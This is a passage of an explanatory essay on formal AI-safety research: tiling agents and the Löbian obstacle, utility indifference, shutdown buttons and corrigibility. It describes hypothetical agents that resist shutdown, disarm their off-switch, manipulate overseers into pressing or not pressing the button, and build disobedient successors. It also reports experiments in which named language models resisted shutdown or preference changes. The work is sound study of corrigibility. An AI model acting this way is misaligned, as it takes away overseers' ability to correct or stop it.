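With a → G in place of φ, a parent that could complete its own step 5 for every action would also have, for each action, a proof that it leads to G. The action of writing 3 and 5 would then pass the test. The child has the same axioms, so it could find that proof, write 3 and 5, and get a product of 15, which would make a theorem of T false. So no system whose theorems are all true can supply the trust that the parent needs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

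The obstacle is that the agent turns down even a copy of itself, which ought to be the easiest successor to accept. This is more serious than the familiar limitation that some true statements have no proof, which would only make a cautious agent turn down some good successors.

### Ever weaker children

A parent with stronger axioms than its child's doesn't have this difficulty. Call the child's system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". A parent that uses T₁ can complete step 5 for a child that uses T₀. Similarly, a parent that uses T₂, which adds the corresponding sentences about T₁ to T₁, can build a child that uses T₁, and so on.

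But each child can prove less than its parent, which is strange for a process meant to be self-improvement. A child with T₀ can't approve any successor of this kind, so an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ has at most a hundred generations ahead of it. If it rewrote itself once a day, it would reach that limit in a little over three months.

The draft offers several ways round this. One of them, parametric polymorphism, comes from Fallenstein, and it is easiest to follow when the goal is to keep something bad from happening. Add to the axioms a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, with no axiom to fix which one. Then add a limited form of trust: if κ is above zero and the system proves a statement about κ, the same statement holds for κ − 1. Finally, let the agent take an action only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen for the next κ steps. An exact copy now passes:

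1. The parent checks the present step directly, and the copy takes over at the next one.
2. The copy will act only on a proof that the κ steps from then on are safe.
3. From the existence of such a proof, the parent may conclude that κ − 1 of those steps are safe.
4. Together with the step it checked itself, that makes κ, which is what its rule demands. (If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove.)

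The parent loses one step of trust at the handover, but by then it also has one fewer step to account for. The axioms stay the same, so the pattern can repeat forever. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the system never proves that κ is above zero and so never trusts itself outright. The drawback is a peculiar rule under which the agent looks κ steps ahead without being able to identify κ. According to the draft's abstract, its technical methods only partially address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

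Unlimited self-trust would not be desirable either. Suppose that G is "somebody presses the button at some point". An agent that trusted its successors completely could prove that the next one will ensure the button is pressed, and so not press it itself. Each successor would reason the same way, and nobody would ever press the button. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

### Adding payoffs

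Expected utility appears in the draft only in what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a "very crude extension" of the yes-or-no case, which attaches payoffs of 20, 0 and −1000 to the registers. If a correct answer is worth 20, leaving the registers alone 0 and a wrong answer −1000, an agent that is 95 percent sure of its answer expects 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1000 = −31 from writing it. It should write only if it is more than about 98 percent sure, and otherwise leave the registers alone. When the penalty for a mistake is this large, an expected utility maximizer behaves much like an agent that insists on proof.

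The same obstacle remains when the goal is expressed in payoffs. Suppose that the child acts only after proving that an action's expected payoff is at least 15. The parent knows that the child will have such a proof, and must infer from this that the expected payoff really is at least 15. This is the same step from □φ to φ, except that φ now contains a number. Numerical payoffs aren't the cause of the problem, since it also arises when G is simply true or false.

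### Which assumptions the obstacle needs

The goal can vary a great deal without removing the problem. Suppose the child has a different goal H, say that one register holds 2 and the two sum to 8. The parent now also needs a proof that H brings about G, which is easy here. It must still infer "a leads to H" from "the child has proved that a leads to H", and Löb's theorem blocks that inference as before. So parent and child needn't have exactly the same goal, but the parent's success must depend on the child being right about something. If the child could not affect whether the parent's goal is met, the parent would have no need to trust the child's proofs.

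Readable code matters at step 2, where the parent must prove that the child acts only on proofs. A parent that can't analyse the child's program can't prove this, so it can't approve any child by this route. Löb's theorem then never comes up, but the parent is worse off than before. Nobody can currently prove such a thing about a large neural network, so a proof-based parent would have to reject a neural child at this step.

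The most important assumption is that the parent acts only on what it can prove. If it may act on a high probability instead, it can be 99 percent confident that the child's conclusions are true without anything like Löb's theorem forcing it to accept any particular conclusion. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle therefore doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with this observation but adds that Armstrong did not prove that any such agent tiles.

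One can also keep the proofs and change what the parent has to prove. A reader of Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013) suggested letting the parent check only that the child acts solely on proofs of safety and builds only children with these same restrictions. A parent could check that, but it would be approving the child's design because it matches its own, without having proved that anything good will come of it. As the reader noted, no descendant could ever improve its basic logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the agent to judge building a child by its consequences, like any other action.

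The LessWrong post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* has a cleverer rule, for an agent X that is trying not to lose. X accepts Y as its successor if and only if the axioms prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself at once, because it obviously can't lose sooner than it does. The argument that X never loses goes step by step:

1. X can't lose in one step, because its designer built it that way.
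2. X accepts only successors that provably can't lose sooner than X. So, if the axioms are sound, the successor can't lose in one step either.
3. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so its successor can't, so X can't lose in three, and so on.

X has to prove only that its successor is no worse than itself, not that X is safe. Whoever is judging X from outside supplies the belief that the axioms are sound. The rule requires readable code, proofs and a notion of losing, but no utility function.

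Across these variations, the results depend mostly on proof. The obstacle in the 2013 draft would disappear without it, while removing every mention of utility would eliminate only the crude extension.

### How the draft asks to be read

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explain what the draft is for. They want to make a start on a conceptual problem, how to describe a decision rule that stably reproduces itself, and they do this by inventing a simple formalism and facing one sharp difficulty that arises in it. They reject three other interpretations:

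- that they think this Gödelian difficulty will prevent AI;
- that the formalism would be good for an actual AI;
- that a real self-modifying AI, with limited computing power and uncertain beliefs, would be much the same thing scaled up, with a few probabilistic and bounded parts added.

One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* said they had understood that MIRI's staff expected, by default, to have to solve the Löb problem to build a Friendly AI.

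The footnote is good evidence that this particular formalism is a modeling convenience. It is part of the draft itself, so it can't be dismissed as a later excuse, and it explicitly rejects reading the formalism as a design or a forecast. But the draft begins by supposing that an intelligent agent has a goal, a preference ordering, or a utility function, and the argument that follows hardly depends on which. The footnote's disclaimer applies to the proof-searching agent, not to the expectation that advanced AI will have goals of some kind and will care whether its successors share them.

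### Vingean reflection

Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) has a section on the problem of trusting a smarter successor, which they call "Vingean reflection". In their 2015 paper on the subject, Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual framework of expected utility maximization is the wrong model for it. A maximizer in that framework evaluates each action by working out everything that would follow, including what its successor would do in every situation. AIXI, for example, computes its own later choices in order to make the present one. An agent that can compute its successor's choices is already as smart as the successor, so the framework leaves out successors that are smarter than the agent.

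They turned to proofs because proofs allow abstract reasoning about a successor. One can prove, without listing everything a program does, that it never does a certain thing. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they knew of no better formal model of this kind of reasoning. Two of MIRI's main authors therefore set the ideal maximizer aside as unsuitable for the question where one might most expect MIRI to rely on it.

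Some tiling constructions do use a ranking of outcomes. Soares had earlier shown with Fallenstein that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic favourable properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) shows that causal graphs (diagrams of which variables influence which) are one such environment if they have a particular structure. The agent is a "meliorizer", which keeps to a default plan unless it can prove that an alternative is better. It therefore has to be able to compare outcomes, but it doesn't have to find the best one.

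In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (November 2018), Nate Soares reported having "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working mainly on something else. In a footnote, he promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". Six months later, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) still listed the paper as forthcoming. Without it, we can't tell whether the solution uses a utility function.

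The same review describes a result by Sam Eisenstat that solves a version of the problem for logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted and improve those probabilities over time. MIRI called it perhaps the most significant public result of 2018 in the research area that covers how an agent can safely delegate to others. Scott Garrabrant, who led this research, nonetheless rated the year's public progress in that area as "limited", one level below the forecast.

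### When the agent could rewrite its own goal

So far, a successor's goal was part of its design, and the difficulty was trusting its reasoning. One can also assume the reasoning can be trusted and ask whether an agent would want to change its goal, a question whose answer depends on the agent's utility function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) studies agents that choose by expected utility, without searching for proofs, and that can replace their own utility functions. Its main conclusion is that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Suppose the best an agent can achieve by its current function is 0.6 out of 1, and it considers switching to a function that gives every outcome a 1. After the switch it would have no reason to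 do anything in particular, and that result is worth 0.1 by its current function. The agent will switch if it scores the future with the utility function it will have by then, because 1 is more than 0.6, but not if it uses its current function, because 0.1 is less than 0.6.

The paper proves that the utility function doesn't need a penalty for self-modification. This is useful because it may be hard to write a penalty that allows only the modifications one wants. But the result rests on some strong assumptions. For instance, the environment can't respond to changes in the agent's internals, and only the agent can alter its utility function.

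This argument depends almost entirely on the utility function, because "judge the future by your present standards" requires standards that can be applied to futures. A yes-or-no goal would be enough in some cases, but the agent in the example compares degrees of success, which requires numbers or at least a ranking.

### Tiling for expected utility maximizers

Demski and colleagues combine the two questions by asking when an agent that maximizes expected utility would have no reason to interfere with its own later choices. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance.

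Having a utility function does not guarantee that an agent tiles, as a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows. Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, while being disposed to refuse has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary expected utility maximizer refuses. If the maximizer could rewrite itself before the toss, it would keep its utility function but turn itself into an agent that pays, so it does not tile.

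Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in, so it pays the $10 and has nothing to gain by binding itself beforehand.

One version of the theory chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. This version is easy to prove to tile if we assume fairness, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For every policy that includes self-modification, another behaves identically without it, so by fairness the two have the same utility. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. But Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that fixes all its choices at once has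 no later self it needs to trust, and the Vingean principle was meant to exclude that situation.

The other version makes each choice separately, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and can't remember its first choice, although it knows which try it is on. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent gives probability q to its other choice being green, its expected payoff is 10q dollars for green and 5 × (1 − q) dollars for red, so it will press red whenever q is below one-third, even though two greens would be best. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem has to rule these cases out.

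The main theorem does so and lets the agent remain ignorant of what it will later choose. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that the agent can now force one of its later choices to be c. By fairness, that is worth the same as behaving identically now, given that the later choice turns out to be c.
2. This can't be worth more than having the best possible later choice.
3. The agent knows that its later self will choose by maximizing expected utility, and it expects the result to be at least as good as the best choice it could name now.
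4. Forcing the choice is therefore never strictly better than leaving it to the later self.

Step 3 replaces the step that Löb's theorem blocked. The proof-based parent needed to show that whatever the child concludes is true, while the expected utility maximizer needs to believe that whatever its later self picks will be as good as the best option. No theorem rules out that belief, but Demski and colleagues have to assume it. They admit that the assumption is strong, compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also let each self-modification change only one later choice, which they call a severe restriction. So they avoid the obstacle, but they do it by assuming much of the trust that a tiling theorem should explain.

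A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens that premise. If the agent's estimate of its later choice's value can be off by some amount ε, the original argument still shows that no self-modification looks better by more than ε. The paper then describes a learning agent whose average error shrinks to zero over time. This requires further conditions, including that the agent not treat its present choice as evidence about its later one. Suppose option A pays 0.9 or 0.2 depending on what the agent does later, and option B pays 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whichever later choice the agent makes. But an agent that associates A with the bad later choice and B with the good one will compare 0.2 with 0.8 and take B. This condition is unnecessary if the agent is required to explore.

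The utility function has become more important since 2013, when it was an afterthought. By 2025 it is part of the agent's definition, and every line of the main proof compares expected utilities. The theorems hold for any utility function that satisfies the fairness and coordination assumptions, whatever goal it represents. Demski and colleagues present them as a first step from abstract rationality towards more realistic agents. They don't forecast that AI systems will contain such a function, though they hope later versions of the theorems will lead to useful conclusions about real systems.

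Demski and colleagues are interested in tiling for humans as well as for successor agents. When a human trusts an AI, the question is when people would have reason to wish they had built the AI differently. The reverse case, in which an AI trusts a human, is about corrigibility, or whether the AI would have any preference for interfering with a human who is trying to shut it down. They say that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice on either question.

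## Why does utility indifference need a utility function, and does the shutdown problem survive without one?

The first formal proposal for getting an AI to accept shutdown was to edit its utility function. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a powerful AI whose motivations nobody fully understands, and a person ready to destroy it with explosives at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. An AI that knows about this will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, while changing nothing else about it.

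### How the correction works

Let u be the AI's utility function, and let X be an event with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement. Suppose someone wires the explosives so that they go off if X = 1 and fail if X = 0. Armstrong sorts the possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Call one such group E, and split it into E₁, where X = 1, and E₀, where X = 0. Let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the average utility in each part, weighted by probability. The corrected utility function v is then:

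- v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) for worlds in E₁
- v = u for all other worlds

The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which equals U(E₀). If X = 1 has probability p, the average over the whole group is p × U(E₀) + (1 − p) × U(E₀) = U(E₀). This doesn't depend on p, so the AI gains nothing by changing p. Nothing the AI learns before X can change this, because the worlds in E₁ and E₀ look identical until then.

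Suppose that the AI values a successful takeover at 100, cooperation at 60 and its own destruction at 0, and that the explosives work 99 percent of the time. An open takeover is then worth 1. A more complicated plan that disables the explosives first and succeeds 90 percent of the time is worth 90, so the uncorrected AI chooses it. With the correction, an open takeover is worth 100 whether or not the explosives go off, and the other plan is still worth 90. The AI therefore attacks openly, and the explosives almost certainly destroy it. The correction removes the AI's reason to disarm the explosives but doesn't make it any less hostile.

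Utility indifference needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because one can't average or subtract ranks. It also needs an explicit utility function, u, that people can access and change, or at least check. They don't have to understand u, which is much of the method's appeal. Armstrong justifies assuming an explicit function by saying that an AI which implements one is "the most likely situation", and cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*.

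That remark is a forecast about how people will build AI, so the critics' reading is right on this point. But the forecast is a brief part of a five-page note, and the proof doesn't depend on it. If the forecast is wrong, the theorem still holds, but nobody will have a u to correct.

Armstrong also saw practical difficulties. Humans probably couldn't sort the possible worlds into the right groups. The AI would be better at it, but leaving the job to the AI is dangerous. An AI that redesigns itself might also keep the correction while defeating its purpose, for example by placing more value on defecting in worlds where X never happens.

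### A button and two utility functions

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies a version of this idea to a shutdown button. In the paper, a corrigible agent must let people turn it off and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, and any agents it builds should be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues first reject two simpler fixes. One is to add penalties for deception and manipulation to the utility function, but the agent would still have reason to search for forms of manipulation that the penalty's definition missed. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The other fix is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. If the programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, it may want to learn whether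 opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

Their formal model has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a final action, which may be to shut down.

The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

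1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause one.
4. It gives the agent reason to build successors and subsystems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Let c be the utility of shutting down after a press. The table shows an agent with three possible first actions.

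| First action | Chance of a press | Normal utility if there is no press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Avoid the button | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Seek the button | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Avoiding the button beats the default when c is below 7.75, and seeking it beats the default when c is above 10.25. At c = 10, the default is worth 10, avoiding the button 9.1 and seeking it 9.9, so the agent leaves the button alone.

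Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper generalizes the lower threshold. For any action that makes a press less likely but lowers normal utility, there is a shutdown payoff low enough that the agent will prefer that action. Theorem 2 shows that for any action that makes a press more likely but lowers normal utility, there is a payoff high enough that the agent will prefer it. An agent whose shutdown payoff is too high can be dangerous, because if it can't reach the button itself, it may do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

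The safe range in the example exists only because manipulation lowers the agent's normal utility by 1. If it lowered it by 0.1, c would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. The right value of c also changes with the agent's prospects. If good luck adds 10 to every normal utility while c stays at 10, the default is worth 15 and avoiding the button is worth 18.1. If bad luck takes 5 off every normal utility, the default is worth 7.5 and seeking the button is worth 9.4.

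### What indifference leaves unsolved

For each first action, utility indifference adds a correction to U_S equal to the expected normal utility if there is no press, minus the expected shutdown utility if there is one. The default in the table is then worth 10 and the two alternatives 9 each, whatever c is. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction shuts down after a press and won't give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely.

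The same proof shows that, until it observes a press, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button. Such an agent has no reason to keep its successors obedient. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Its normal utility is 9.99 if the software halts the machines on command and 10 if the software ignores the command. If someone presses the button, U_S is 0 with the obedient software and −1,000 with the disobedient software. The correction for the disobedient software is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which raises the value of that software after a press to 10. The agent therefore chooses the disobedient software for a gain of 0.01, and nobody can stop the machines.

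The agent also has reason to "manage the news". Suppose that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent values just watching the coin at 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Given that the button isn't pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. In a more dangerous version, an agent that can't reach the button commits itself to destructive acts whenever it has bad luck, so that humans will shut it down in just those cases.

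Some of these faults are specific to this version of the correction. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors, though it still makes agents take bad gambles. They also suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the news problem. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes a 2016 proposal of this kind, Jessica Taylor's causal indifference. The agent calculates what would happen if an outside intervention set the shutdown instruction one way or the other. An intervention that keeps the button unpressed doesn't affect the coin, so building the arm is worth only 5. This agent also prepares for shutdown and avoids building successors that would disobey, but it still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

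Other difficulties would remain even with a perfect correction. Designers would still have to define shutdown for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the work would keep parts of the agent running for days. Designers would also have to decide how much the agent should spend on keeping its successors obedient. If it must do so at any cost, it may use up enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

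Soares and colleagues write in the 2015 paper, and repeat in its conclusion, that they don't study the problem in order to "literally attach shutdown buttons to real agents". They want a small formal model that helps them understand corrigibility. They suggest that further solutions may mean abandoning utility maximization entirely, and think it quite likely that their framework "will look nothing like the framework in which we will eventually represent corrigible reasoning".

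That is strong evidence that the button and the two utility functions are modeling conveniences. The disclaimer does not extend to the paper's motivating claim, that intelligent agents will by default have incentives to deceive or resist programmers whose goals differ from theirs. Soares and colleagues expect those incentives to be hard to prevent in any framework. But their argument for this, at the start of the paper, concerns agents that maximize expected utility, so extending it to other agents requires a separate argument.

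### Thornley's theorems

The theorems in Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) assume that the agent acts as if it has beliefs and preferences, but not that a utility function represents those preferences.

In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press, because doing so moves probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press for the same reason.

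The theorem has six conditions. The agent's preferences must be transitive, and they must not depend on what other options are available. The agent must think at least one step ahead. It must prefer a higher chance of a better result, and it must not care when probability moves between results it likes equally. Finally, it must not care about tampering for its own sake. None of these conditions requires complete preferences, so the incentive to tamper with the button does not depend on having a utility function, even an as-if one.

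The agent still needs a preference about whether the button is pressed, and Thornley's Second Theorem shows why agents with complete preferences will usually have one. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short life to two in a long one. Each short life can therefore match at most one long life, so the agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of the 36 possible pairs.

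The Third Theorem, which also requires complete preferences, shows that patient agents will give up something they value to control the button. Suppose that the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that a day without discoveries before shutdown makes no difference to it. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow and discover 101 facts that day. The patience that makes an agent useful also makes it willing to give up more to stay switched on.

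These theorems don't apply to Armstrong's correction because it makes the agent's preferences depend on its other options, since the payoff for shutdown varies with what the agent could otherwise have achieved. But such agents have the faults that Soares and colleagues found. One could also train an agent to dislike tampering, though Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An agent punished in training for blocking the button might still build a decoy button, use misleading arguments or enlist another agent to help. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

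*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects that the First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. A request also gives the agent evidence. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 and stopping at 8, and a human's urgent request convinces it that continuing carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The expected value of continuing is now 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the agent stops.

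This works only if the agent's preferences count the catastrophe as bad. If they don't, the request gives it no reason to stop, and people want a shutdown button partly for agents whose preferences have turned out wrong. Thorstad answers that an agent that sometimes fails to do what we want is a long way from one that causes an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right as a criticism of inferring extinction directly from the theorem. But the theorem still holds for an agent whose preferences are bad enough, so the danger depends on how likely such preferences are.

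### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley's own proposal, published in 2025, is to train agents that have preferences only between lives (or "trajectories") of the same length, a condition called POST. Such an agent may prefer five paperclips to four in a short life, and twenty to nineteen in a long one, but it has no preference between any short life and any long one.

A lack of preference is different from indifference. Someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint may have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. If they were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. A utility function can't represent these preferences, because it would have to give pistachio the same number as both kinds of mint while giving mint with chips a higher number than plain mint.

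Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a short life, in which it expects to make 5 paperclips, or a long one, in which it expects to make 20. Resisting shutdown would raise the probability of a long life to 0.9, but the agent would make one fewer paperclip either way. An expected utility maximizer that values paperclips resists, because it expects 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.5 paperclips if it resists and 12.5 if it doesn't. A POST agent compares 5 with 4 and 20 with 19. Not resisting is better at both lengths, so it doesn't resist. If resisting didn't reduce the number of paperclips, this comparison would not settle the choice, so the argument relies on that reduction.

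Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, a POST agent still maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is, but it has no single function that ranks all outcomes. The agent still tries to do well in the short lives, unlike an agent with the 2015 correction, which acts as if nobody will ever press the button. But Thornley's aim is narrower than that of the 2015 paper, since the proposal doesn't require the agent to repair its button or make its successors obedient.

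An agent with incomplete preferences may accept a series of bad trades that leads to the sure losses described in coherence arguments. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for engineering purposes it only has to be possible to build an agent that does it.

There is some experimental support. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents to collect coins in small grid worlds and to vary the lengths of their lives. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between the available lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each.

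Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much performance. Suppose pressing a button lengthens a game and raises the number of coins within reach from 1 to 100. An ordinary agent presses it every time, while the neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the longer game can make the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, since it judges an agent only against the best result for each game length.

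### Specifying behaviour, or adding values

Carey and Everitt make no assumption about how the agent chooses. They define a property that they call shutdown instructability by what the agent does and what follows from it. It has three parts:

- Obedience: if the human asks the agent to shut down, it does.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. The agent has to behave in a way that keeps the human vigilant.
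- Caution: shutting the agent down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline of zero.

Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would never want to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the agent's expected benefit to the human is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it obeys, so the overall result is at least as good as always shutting down. Caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected benefit of at least zero.

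Their example is a chatbot that aims to keep people talking. Suppose half its users gain 1 from a longer conversation and the other half lose 1. If the chatbot doesn't interfere with the users' judgment and stops when they ask, its expected benefit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The proof would also hold for a planner, a neural network or a lookup table.

The model still includes a utility function for the human, which Carey and Everitt need to define benefit, vigilance and caution. By dropping the assumption that the agent maximizes utility, they obtain a property that one can test without looking inside the machine. But they lose an account of how to produce it, since their proposed algorithm relies on good approximations of vigilance and caution. The definition also permits some manipulation if the net effect is good. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into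 giving it more computing power.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) keeps the maximizing agent but changes what it maximizes. Nayebi proves that no single reward signal can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a class of environments where the agent can tamper with its rewards and the reward signal mistakenly gives positive scores to some catastrophes. The proposed agent instead maximizes a weighted sum of five separate scores. In decreasing order of weight, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

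Suppose the weights are 7 for approval, 5 for the off switch, 4 for truth, 3 for irreversible effects and 1 for the task. The scores for approval, truth and the task each run from −1 to 1, and the score for irreversible effects runs from −1 to 0. Waiting for approval instead of acting without it raises the total by 14. Waiting also leaves the off switch as it was, and the scores for truth, irreversible effects and the task can change the total by at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13. No task is therefore attractive enough to make the agent act without approval.

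The weighted sum is still a utility function, but unlike the one in the 2015 model, it scores how the agent treats its overseer as well as what it achieves. In Thornley's terms, the agent now cares about tampering for its own sake. Nayebi proves that failures remain unlikely if the agent learns the five scores accurately enough and plans well enough, but Thornley doubts that we can get it to learn them. Nayebi also secures obedient successors by defining the act of building one so that it copies the agent's values, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would choose to pass them on. Nayebi says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

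### Yudkowsky and Soares's restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the puzzle in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask for an AI that would let someone press a button to switch it from one utility function, U1, to another, U2. Adding a line of code that makes the switch fails because an AI that maximizes U1 and can edit its code will delete that line. Combining or rescaling the two functions has the same problem as in the 2015 model. They say MIRI ran workshops on the problem, with an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist among the participants, and nobody found a really good idea.

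In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't claiming that real AIs will have utility functions that programmers can set as they like. They compare the puzzle to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope. They also complain that a surprising number of people saw the simple mathematics and concluded, "They expect AI to be simple and mathematical." They took the same position in the 2015 paper, so they didn't invent it to answer later critics.

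They do conclude, however, that difficulties in toy models suggest difficulties in real AI, and that real-world complications won't make the problem easier. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, another page of the supplement, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" and argues that the thinking that gets an AI past obstacles in a hard technical problem will also get it past its programmers' restrictions. Raemon (2025), who reposted the material on LessWrong, recalls a draft line saying that the intuitions from this work were the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard. If this paraphrase from memory is accurate, MIRI's confidence depends heavily on the toy model.

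Several replies to Raemon's post *Why corrigibility is hard and important* question whether the toy model can support the claim that corrigibility is hard. One commenter says that MIRI's failure to solve the problem doesn't justify much confidence in its difficulty, because the 2015 paper considers only expected utility maximizers and gives weak arguments for that restriction. Another calls von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality a "dead-end" and says that building it into a toy environment can make the problem unsolvable. This commenter points out that none of the many agents produced by evolution fit the axioms well, and suspects that the computation required is part of the reason. A defender replies that the axioms are the best available theory of rational agents, and that the gaps in Newton's theory of gravity are no reason to throw out its predictions.

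Commenters also disagree about the experimental evidence. In a 2024 experiment, the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people had predicted this since the 2000s. A critic replies that later work found equally capable models that didn't resist, and concluded that capability mostly didn't explain the behavior.

A similar dispute concerns a Palisade Research study that Thorstad describes. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how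 to comply. The critic concludes that the models were confused about their task. A Palisade employee answers that some resistance persisted after explicit instructions about priorities, and that it increased when those instructions appeared in the developer's prompt instead of the user's.

These experiments measure whether models resist shutdown, which can result from an instruction-following error as well as from a preference for staying switched on. They don't test expected utility theory, and the First Theorem doesn't depend on it. The commenters' objection to the axioms is stronger against the claim that capable agents will nearly always have a preference about the button, because Thornley's proof of that claim requires completeness.

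## What did MIRI say its formal work was for?

The disclaimers in the tiling draft and the corrigibility paper each apply to only one model. MIRI also explained its research as a whole several times between 2013 and 2018, and these explanations are the best evidence that its utility functions were a modeling convenience.

### The 2014 agenda

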